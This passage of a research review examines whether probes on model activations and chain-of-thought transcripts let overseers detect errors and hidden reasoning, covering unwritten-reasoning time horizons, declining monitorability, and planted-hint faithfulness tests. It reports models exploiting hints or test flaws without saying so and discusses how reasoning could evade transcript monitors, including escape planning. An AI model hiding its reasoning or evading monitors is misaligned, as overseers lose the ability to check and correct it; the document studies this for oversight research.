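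In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, would reach the correct final answer to mathematics problems. For each model and each of three problem sets, they chose 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples, half of them solved correctly, so guessing would score 50 percent. A small network that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generated anything, scored between 60 and 76.4 percent. BERT, an older language model trained to make the same prediction from the text, scored 1.6 to 7.3 points lower.

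Letting the probe read the reasoning as well didn't always improve its accuracy. For Llama on olympiad problems, the probe scored 76.4 percent before the first token and 75.9 percent after the last. On algebra questions it improved from 60 to 69.4 percent. Afzal and colleagues suggest that where later steps don't help, the early activations may already contain the answer. Their own stopping test gives little support for this. When they interrupted Llama halfway through olympiad problems and asked for an answer, it matched the eventual one in only 28 of 100 cases, although the probe had already reached its highest accuracy. The interruption probably caused some of the mismatches, since only 57 answers matched even when Llama was interrupted 99 percent of the way through. Still, the probe seems to have been predicting whether Llama would succeed rather than checking an answer it already had.

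Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, labelled intermediate answers instead. They split transcripts from six reasoning models wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. The probe, which was often purely linear, took the last layer's activations at the end of each piece as input.

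The probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.7. It exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems, though that test had only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. The probe's probabilities were usually within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies. Results were mixed on unfamiliar material. For an 8-billion-parameter model, probes transferred well between grade-school problems and MATH, a set of competition problems, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.83. The same probes had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.63 on logic puzzles, and their probabilities on AIME were off by an average of 25 and 28 percentage points.

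Some of the signal appeared before the model had written the answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way into a piece and peaked at 79 percent. However, about 77 percent of the intermediate answers in this data were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the share of answers that were correct.

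Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the reasoning at the first answer the probe rated at 85 percent or higher. This cut token use by 24 percent, and accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't make full use of that information.

### The same step as text and as activations

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether activations reveal errors that the text does not. They trained a linear probe on final-answer labels for 100 competition problems. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953 on complete transcripts for 200 other problems. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong transcripts and 4.87 for correct ones.

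The probe had an AUROC of 0.787 when it used only the first step of the reasoning. A classifier reached 0.590 using the text of that step, represented as word counts with more weight given to rarer words (TF-IDF). Yuan and colleagues call the difference of 0.197 a "concealment gap".

The gap between the probe's score and the text classifier's is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the probe's score runs from 0.634 to 0.840, so its lower end is barely above the text classifier's score, which is also uncertain. The paper also gives 89 cases for this result in one place and 200 in another. A more basic problem is that the two classifiers had different information. The text classifier received only the words of the first step, while the activations at that step also carry information from the question. A probe that detected only that the question was hard could therefore produce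 a gap like this, even if the model concealed nothing.

Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a text classifier eleven features of the complete transcript, such as how often the model backtracked. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, and their probe reached 0.81. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question from models that run the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens, a probe had an AUROC of 0.740 on 73 held-out pairs, but a word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75 percent of the pairs.

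### Readable information and used information

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal in four ways, with Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They first tried steering, which subtracts the probe's error direction from the activations as the model writes:

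h′ = h − α(h · w)w

Here w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The largest gain in accuracy was 4 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model at α = 8. The same setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. The researchers then generated 12 attempts per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave accuracies of 62 and 70 percent, while a majority vote gave 75 percent for both models. Asking the models to revise all their answers lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking only when the answer was known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.

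In the last test, Yuan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied activations from a correct attempt into a new attempt at the same problem. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 65 to 35 percent, and it fell to zero when they instead used an equal blend of the two runs' activations.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates errors but doesn't cause them. An overseer can still use it to decide which answers need a second attempt or a human check. But suppressing the signal is unlikely to improve the reasoning, and a high error score doesn't prove that the model knew about a mistake and hid it.

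The evidence against a causal role is weaker than the verdict suggests. Incoherent output after patching may only mean that activations from two runs don't fit together. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. But the reported figures look like multiples of one fifteenth, so the model may have solved only two more problems.

Using a probe to choose among several attempts at the same question tests diagnosis, not causation, because the probe only ranks finished work. A probe that could recognize good reasoning should clearly beat a random choice, but across the settings tested, the probe's choices ranged from 2 points worse than random to 6 points better. A probe that mainly responds to the question would do about as badly, since the question is the same for every attempt.

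### Is the probe measuring difficulty?

Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe that detects only which question is being answered, and gives every attempt at the easy one the same higher score, cannot distinguish correct from wrong attempts at the same question, but its AUROC is still 0.90. The ten correct and ten wrong attempts make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the correct attempt is at the easy question and the wrong one is at the hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same question, and these ties count as half. The probe misranks the one remaining pair, in which the correct attempt is at the hard question and the wrong one is at the easy question.

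Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between questions)

where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question, or 0.18 in the example. If a study has only one attempt per question, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC cannot show by itself that the probe reads anything about the attempt.

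A problem's difficulty alone can predict whether a solution is correct about as well as published probes do. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. The method had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the question or the solution. The probe studies that Bulut cites report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

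Bulut then rebuilt an early probe using 128 MATH problems, each with 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all the problems were pooled. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC within each problem averaged 0.496, no better than guessing, and it stayed near chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better, with 0.556 after 32 tokens. Probes fitted to single problems found a strong early signal in only three of the 22. In two of those three, the failed attempts were far shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

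Models represent how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained linear probes on 60 models and found a rank correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty ratings on competition mathematics. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a model's code would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the effect of prompt length. The model had not yet written the code, so the probe could not have been detecting a mistake in it.

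The relevant measure of difficulty here is how hard a problem is for the particular model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that probes could read model difficulty separately from human difficulty, although less accurately. Model difficulty also became harder to read when a model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC of a linear probe applied before generation fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76. A longer computation probably leaves more of the outcome undecided at the start, which would limit early forecasts of computed judgments in particular.

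Two controls can separate a question's difficulty from a judgment about the reasoning. Researchers can predict success from the question alone, ideally with a probe on the activations before generation, then measure how much the activations during reasoning improve the prediction. They can also sample many attempts at each question and compare the right and wrong attempts at the same question. Bulut applied the first control to two small models, using features of the question's text as the baseline. Adding early signals from the reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the difference, −0.054 to +0.167, is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

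Yuan and colleagues applied the second control to complete transcripts. In four models, wrong attempts scored higher than correct ones at the same problems, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. So the probe's scores do seem to reflect something about the attempt, but much less than the headline figure of 0.953 suggests. This control doesn't test the first step, where the supposed concealment gap appears.

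The probes that Zhang and colleagues trained may capture more information about the reasoning, because they read activations at points where the model had just reached an answer. The probes' success at stopping the model early doesn't show that they do, since a probe that measured only difficulty would also stop it early on easy problems and late on hard ones. Bulut predicts that the two controls would substantially shrink their results. Until someone runs those controls, it is reasonable to treat very early correctness probes mainly as measures of difficulty and to leave the question open for later ones.

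A measure of difficulty is still useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs to send each problem to a suitable model, matching the best single model on MATH at up to 70 percent lower cost. An overseer could likewise spend more time checking answers to hard questions. But if the model gives two conflicting answers to the same question, the question's difficulty doesn't indicate which is more likely to be correct.

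### Finding the step that went wrong

Subhnil and colleagues used rollout labels to classify wrong transcripts by how they failed. They tested Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A transcript is a "capability gap" if the model had almost no chance of reaching a correct answer from the start, and a "near miss" if it could still have reached one throughout. A transcript that became unrecoverable partway through is a "PIT", and the step where this happened is the "PIT step".

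The PIT step is the first checkpoint for which no rollout rate exceeds 0.1 at that checkpoint or any later one. If the rates at successive checkpoints are 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0, the PIT step is at the fifth checkpoint. The zero at the third doesn't count, because the rate rises again at the fourth.

They then trained probes on different labels and compared the probes' guesses about where the PIT step falls with a length rule, which always picks the same relative position in a transcript. This rule is a strong baseline because PIT steps typically come late, 70 to 75 percent of the way through.

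| Training labels | What the probe could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Predict wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 | At 8 billion parameters, missed 81% of PITs, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses |
| Rollout rates | Separate PITs from near misses with an AUROC of 0.91 | At 8 billion parameters, came within two steps of the PIT step in at most 43% of cases, against 50% for the length rule |
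| The PIT step itself | At 4 billion parameters, come within two steps in 46.3% of cases | The length rule managed 46.9% and did at least as well in all ten runs |

A wrong answer counts as "missed" if the probe gave it at least a 50 percent chance of being right. The probe trained on final answers was least useful for transcripts where one step had ruined a solvable problem, and for problems beyond the model's ability. It worked better when the model could easily have succeeded on another try. An overseer who relied on it would therefore miss many of the errors that resampling is least likely to fix.

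The 0.91 in the table is less impressive than it looks, because a near miss by definition has a higher rollout rate at the end than a PIT, and the probe learned to predict that rate. Training design can even reverse how a probe ranks the two. At 8 billion parameters, the probe trained on final answers scored a random PIT as more likely to be correct than a random near miss 76 percent of the time. Another probe, trained on rollout rates for wrong transcripts, did so only 40 percent of the time. Both probes read the same activations, but they differed in more than their labels.

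The activations may still contain the location of the error. An average of five probes trained on the PIT step beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one of two versions. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels were the main obstacle, because each label was based on only 4 to 16 continuations. A direct search using rollouts came within two steps of the PIT step in 80.4 percent of cases, but that figure overstates the search's advantage because the same rollouts defined the correct location.

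### Right answers from wrong chains

When a chain of thought ends in a wrong answer, its activations can sometimes still lead the model to the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) showed this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using activation patching on grade-school arithmetic problems. They had a model reason step by step, then copied one token's activation vector at one layer into a second run, where it replaced the vector at the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer.

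Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 percent of the problems when answering directly and 84.6 percent when reasoning. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5 percent of problems, including all but six of those the model had got wrong when reasoning. "At least one" is a lenient standard, because a 180-token reasoning chain patched at 16 layers allows nearly 3,000 attempts. Successful patches were also less common in wrong chains than in correct ones. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones of the same length, 20.7 percent of the patches still worked, so most successes depended on what the vector contained.

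But many patches seem to have restarted the computation instead of retrieving its result, so a successful patch does not show that the model had already worked out the answer. Patches from the first quarter of the chain, before the model had much time to compute anything, succeeded most often. After a patch, the model answered correctly 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, compared with 10.8 percent when it answered at once.

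Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. They labelled each vector by whether patching it in gave the right answer. A linear probe predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for a Qwen model. For each question, they then took the mean of the successful vectors, subtracted half the mean of the failed ones, and rotated the last vector of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction.

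This single change raised average accuracy from 46 to 85 percent for Llama and from 52 to 86 percent for Qwen, above the 69 and 77 percent they reached by reasoning. It also corrected 64 to 70 percent of the answers that the models had got wrong both with and without reasoning. Unlike the patches that Yuan and colleagues tried, it left the model able to write coherently. Changing activations can therefore improve a model's answers, even if changing them along a probe's error direction does not.

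However, the method uses the correct answer to decide which vectors count as successful, so on a multiple-choice question it might simply select vectors that favour the right letter. One could check this by building a direction for a wrong answer in the same way and testing whether it steers the model just as easily. The method does not yet help an overseer with new questions, because finding a direction that works requires already knowing the right answer. A direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46 percent for Llama and 50 percent for Qwen, and a predictor trained to find the direction from the prompt did not improve accuracy either.

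## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

A model has to write down its reasoning only when the steps are too many, and too dependent on one another, to fit into a single pass through its layers. The number of steps that fit rose sharply in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, can solve, without writing any steps, competition mathematics problems that take a strong student about half an hour, although it may have seen some of the problems in training.

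The limit on how much a model can work out without writing it down determines how much an overseer can establish from a transcript. Some of the reasoning has to appear in the text only if a task exceeds that limit. On easier tasks the model may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to, so the transcript could omit any part of it.

### Why long chains of steps pass through the text

Each layer of a transformer builds its vector for a token from the vectors one layer down, at that token and the tokens before it. If h(t, ℓ) is the vector at token t and layer ℓ, then

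h(t, ℓ) = F(h(1, ℓ − 1), h(2, ℓ − 1), …, h(t, ℓ − 1))

Suppose each layer can perform one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. A vector at layer n then reflects at most n steps, so the limit for a model with L layers is L steps. A longer text doesn't raise this limit, because a result that first appears at layer 3 of one token is available to the next token only from layer 4 up.

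Only a written token returns to the lowest layer, where the chain can go on for another L steps. If the model writes k tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain is

(k + 1) × L

Suppose a toy model with 4 layers has to add 3, 8, 5, 9, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1, 8 and 5, which takes ten additions. If it works from left to right and each layer does one addition, it reaches 27 on its first run and writes that down. It reaches 45 on the second run, writes that down too, and reaches 58 on the third. If it could write down only one subtotal, it would have two runs and could do at most eight additions.

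A cleverer toy model could add the numbers in pairs without writing anything down. Its first layer would turn eleven numbers into six, the second would leave three, the third two and the fourth one. The argument therefore applies only to steps that depend on one another. If the rule reversed the digits of the running total after every addition, adding in pairs would fail, because each step would depend on the previous total. The seventeen trial divisions that settle whether 3,599 is prime are independent, so a wide enough network could do them all at once, and a transcript that lists them one by one may only reflect a habit.

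Real layers don't perform exactly one step each, so researchers can't calculate the limit from the number of layers alone. The derivation shows that a limit exists, but they have to find it by experiment.

The need to write down intermediate results also doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the tokens. The toy model has to pass on its subtotal, but it could write "apple" for 27 if it had learned to read "apple" as 27 on the next run. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned language from human text. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines this with the need to write. The need to write follows from the architecture, but legibility has only been observed in models so far, and more training could change it.

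Astra shows signs of such a change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers could generally follow the raw reasoning, but it contained more phrases with no clear meaning, and they expected context to explain only some of them. They also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task.

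Even a legible transcript can leave out the last steps of the reasoning. After writing 45, the toy model makes two more additions before it answers, and it can make up to four in one run. If it then gave a false total, the transcript would contain both subtotals but not the correct total, 58. An overseer could finish this sum, but the more steps a model can take in one run, the more of its final reasoning it can leave out.

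### Needing to write and tending to write

Much of the evidence for reading transcripts may concern reasoning that models tend to write down but don't have to. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, though they didn't need to write that in order to hack. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how many such cases were caught because the model had to write out its reasoning. Reasoning written only out of habit could disappear from transcripts if a model learns that someone reads them, or if its developer penalizes long ones.

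Common tests of faithfulness also don't show whether a model needs to write out its reasoning or only does so out of habit. In experiments with planted hints, for example, a model can usually follow the hint without writing any reasoning, so the hint's absence from the transcript is weak evidence about what a model would leave out on harder problems.

OpenAI picked mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then told the model to solve them secretly while writing software. A monitor that could see both the transcript and the model's actions detected this every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that a model can complete without written reasoning.

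That inference holds only if the part of a task that reveals the model's judgment is also the part it has to write down. A model asked whether a company's accounts are fraudulent may have to write out dozens of sums, but it could draw its conclusion from them in one step without writing that step down.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning

To find the limit, researchers forbid written reasoning and test which problems the model still solves. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this with 43 benchmarks ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It reports the limit as a time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. A horizon of three minutes measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model thinks, since the model answers at once.

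GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about three minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports the researchers' median forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Astra seems to have reached that point within months. On competition mathematics, AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which could have inflated its figure by letting it recall answers instead of working them out. AISI also had limited time for testing.

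AISI returned to the subject in December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives a horizon of about 40 minutes for Astra and 6 minutes or less for every model tested before it. The September and December figures for Astra differ, but both imply a jump of roughly seven to nine times.

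The follow-up to the Redwood study offers a second measurement, based on 37 benchmarks. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, so the model gets only one run through its layers after reading the question. The method fits a curve to the share of tasks that the model solves, after correcting for lucky guesses, as the human time t increases:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

H is the horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Astra on the 31 single-token benchmarks, H was 150 minutes and b was 0.28. With these values, the curve falls slowly, from 80 percent on one-minute tasks to 50 percent on tasks of two and a half hours, and it would still be at 42 percent on eight-hour tasks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks, and the collection has too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail.

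The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

| Model | Test | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Redwood Research's benchmarks | 3.0 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, mathematics, September | 3.6 minutes |
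| Best model before Astra | AISI, mathematics, December | about 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, mathematics, September | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, mathematics, December | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Redwood Research's benchmarks, real tasks only | 2.5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, without the benchmarks it had nearly mastered | 9.2 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same real tasks plus ten imaginary benchmarks | 18.7 minutes |

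One reader of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that nothing in the data supports the zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of any new two- to four-hour tasks. One of the researchers replied that Astra does badly on some much shorter tasks, solving only 31 percent of sudokus and 15 percent of KenKen number puzzles.

The objection seems right about the median, which depends heavily on the invented scores. With a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks, it is 1.6 hours. The bottom of the range varies less, staying between 6 and 13 minutes under every assumption the researchers tried. But GPT-5.5's interval runs from under one minute to 62 minutes, so the pooled horizons alone are not enough to establish a jump between the two models.

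Scores on individual benchmarks are more convincing. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. On competition mathematics it scored 77 percent, up from 39 percent. Its horizon there was about 24 minutes, close to AISI's September figure, though both tests may be contaminated if they draw on published problems.

On chained lookups, where each answer is the key for the next lookup, Astra made no mistakes, even with ten lookups in a row. GPT-5.5 got 63 percent right. Memorization is a poorer explanation for Astra's success here, because testers can generate as many new chains as they like. A frontier model can now do ten dependent steps in a single run, as many as the toy model's sum requires.

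### Room to compute, and what fits in it

Some problems seem to need more tokens to compute over rather than more depth. In another test, the researchers added a string of counting numbers after the question and confirmed that Astra produced no hidden reasoning tokens. The numbers gave Astra no information, but with 500 of these filler tokens, its score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points. Filler made little difference on most other benchmarks and lowered the score on one.

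Filler can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps, because the numbers are part of the question and the model can't use them to pass a result back to its lowest layer. They do give the model more positions at which to work in parallel, which probably explains the gain. Text that looks empty to an overseer may therefore still help a model compute. Li and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced seemingly idle steps in a transcript. This showed that the wording of those steps didn't matter, though the extra positions may still have helped.

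A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Astra's horizon ranges from 15 seconds on KenKen puzzles to 2.6 hours on judging from an agent's actions whether it is sabotaging its work. An overseer would do better to have the model answer the kind of question at hand with and without written reasoning. If the answers often differ, the model probably needs the written reasoning. This comparison doesn't require an answer key, so a weak overseer can make it. But it assumes that the model tries equally hard both times. A model that deliberately failed without a transcript would make its transcripts look more necessary than they are.

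Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about how much harm a model could do with half an hour's worth of unwritten reasoning. One argued that even four minutes' worth of planning is enough for a model to consider whether to escape, and that it can do this any number of times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are competent.

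The serial-depth argument is relevant to this dispute because it implies a limit on how many steps in a row a standard model can compute without writing anything down. The model can do new hidden computation at every token, but each time it starts again from the lowest layer. It can build on hidden results from earlier tokens as it moves up the layers, so a chain of hidden steps ends at the top layer. To carry out a longer plan, the model has to put something it can use later into its text or actions, even if that trace looks harmless.

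### Why the limit is rising

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a separate weakness, controllability, which is how well a model can shape its transcript when instructed to. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects transcripts to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

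*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reliably do better without written reasoning once they are fully trained. Perplexity, the study's measure of pretraining quality, is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 represents the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. Models with lower perplexity tend to be better in other ways too, so this correlation can't isolate the cause.

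However, pretraining could plausibly drive the trend, because it directly rewards unwritten reasoning wherever a little of it helps to predict a token. When a training text contains "59 × 61 =", for example, the model has a single run to predict what follows, and its loss falls if it can do the multiplication within that run. If this is the main cause, companies can't stop the trend without giving up much of what makes their new models better. draganover asks every leading lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their horizons, as OpenAI has done.

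OpenAI was more optimistic a year earlier. Its December 2025 paper, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, described most frontier reasoning models as fairly monitorable and found no meaningful damage to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale of the time. It also found that overseers could make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, though it costs more to run. The smaller model may be easier to monitor because, by the serial-depth argument, a model with fewer layers has to write more often to get through the same chain of steps.

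### Depth without text

A standard transformer sends its vectors through each layer once per token. With recurrent depth, it sends them through the same block of layers several times before it chooses a token. If the toy model runs its four layers three times, it can make twelve additions and finish the sum without writing a subtotal. With r repetitions of all its layers, the longest possible chain becomes

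(k + 1) × r × L

There is still a limit, but it is r times as high. The repetitions reuse the same weights, so the higher limit can't be inferred from the model's size.

In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so no step has to appear as text. The chain can continue for as long as the developer allows. Each step can also carry much more information than a token, since a vector holds thousands of numbers and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17 bits. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

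Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth. OpenAI says Astra uses only a small amount, and that this contributed little to the decline in monitorability. The company attributes the decline to a jump in general intelligence, not to the architecture or to any direct training pressure on the transcript.

Critics reply that the decline is too large for that. By one rough extrapolation, a model of Astra's general ability should have had a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's test, not 30. They argue that something else must have changed, and that recurrence is a known change that would tend to lengthen the horizon. They also suspect that the pretraining data contributed, since it may now include many discussions of how companies monitor transcripts. Those discussions could teach a model to control what it writes, but they would hardly account for better mental arithmetic.

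Astra's benchmark scores are inconclusive. Some of its largest gains over GPT-5.5 came on tasks where extra depth should help, such as causal reasoning (from 44 to 100 percent) and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (from 28 to 92 percent). Yet it gained only 6 points on sudoku and 12 on KenKen, which also involve long chains of dependent steps. The cleanest test would compare two models that differ only in whether they have the repetitions. OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning supports the critics' mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's jump the mechanism explains.

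### Reading a model that writes nothing

A probe can still be used when a model reasons without writing text, because latent thoughts are activations too. If the toy model repeats its layers three times, the subtotal 27 should be present in its vectors after the first repetition and 45 after the second. A researcher could train a probe on sums with known subtotals and apply it after each repetition. The repeated block takes its own output as input each time, which gives some reason to hope that one probe would work after every repetition.

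In ordinary reasoning models, a probe can sometimes read an answer long before the text reveals it. The models in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* are a closer comparison, but a probe on them did about as well as counting words. Those models also wrote text, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would work if they hadn't.

A probe is also narrower than a transcript because it detects only what its designer chose to look for. Someone who reads "27" and then "45" in a transcript can work out that the model is adding numbers without having expected it to. The designer of a probe for subtotals must already know that there is a sum. Similarly, a probe trained to detect "prime" and "composite" would not show that the model had begun to work on a different question.

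An overseer who depends on checking a model's work loses the most when the reasoning isn't written down. If a probe gives a 97 percent probability that a number is composite, the overseer has no factors to multiply. To recover the factors from the model's unwritten reasoning, a researcher would need a probe trained to read them out. A weak overseer could then check the answer by multiplying them.

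## Does the transcript report the reasoning that produced the answer?

A transcript usually includes part of the reasoning that produced the answer. When researchers plant a hint that changes a model's answer, in many transcripts the model never gives the hint as a reason. But when a model can use a hint only by working through several steps, those steps almost always appear in the text. Transcripts are therefore better evidence of the calculations a model had to write out than of other influences on its answer.

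### What a faithful transcript would contain

Suppose a user asks whether 3,599 is prime and adds that a Stanford professor thinks so. The model writes out correct divisions by the first sixteen primes, stops at 53 and answers "prime". It may have overlooked the next prime, 59, which divides 3,599, or it may have stopped early because of the professor. The transcript would look the same either way, but in the second case it would leave out what decided the answer.

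A transcript is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets three conditions for faithfulness. First, each step has to matter. If someone can replace a statement with its negation and still get the same answer, that statement was irrelevant. Second, the conclusion has to depend on the reasoning. Third, the reasoning has to be complete enough for a reader to predict the model's behaviour from it.

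A transcript can be faithful without being a valid argument, and vice versa. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the transcript validly derives it. If a model recalls that 3,599 = 59 × 61 and then invents a search for the factors, the transcript is unfaithful, but an overseer can still confirm the answer by multiplying. A transcript that accurately records a muddled calculation is faithful but invalid.

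### Planted hints

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the transcript mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, and that this feature changed the answers without appearing in the transcripts.

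Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with questions from MMLU and GPQA. Redwood Research reproduces their six hints in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026):

- a user's suggestion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square beside the right option in ten examples and beside the hinted option in the real question
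- an answer key in the question's metadata
- grading code that reveals the expected answer
- a message saying that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system and giving the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of cases. The transcripts that omitted the hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

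Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. A case counted only if the model switched from a different answer to the hinted one. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that appeared as text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model openly relied on the hint in its transcript in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported.

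Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of that difference. The choice of judge probably explains some of it too. Redwood Research couldn't reproduce the original R1 results either. When Claude 3 Opus judged Redwood's R1 transcripts, the rate was close to the published one, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as far more faithful.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases three ways. A search for telltale phrases classified 74.4 percent as faithful, although the paper's breakdown by hint implies about 82 percent. The search plus a panel of three language models gave 82.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7 percent. The gap between the last two methods depended heavily on the hint.

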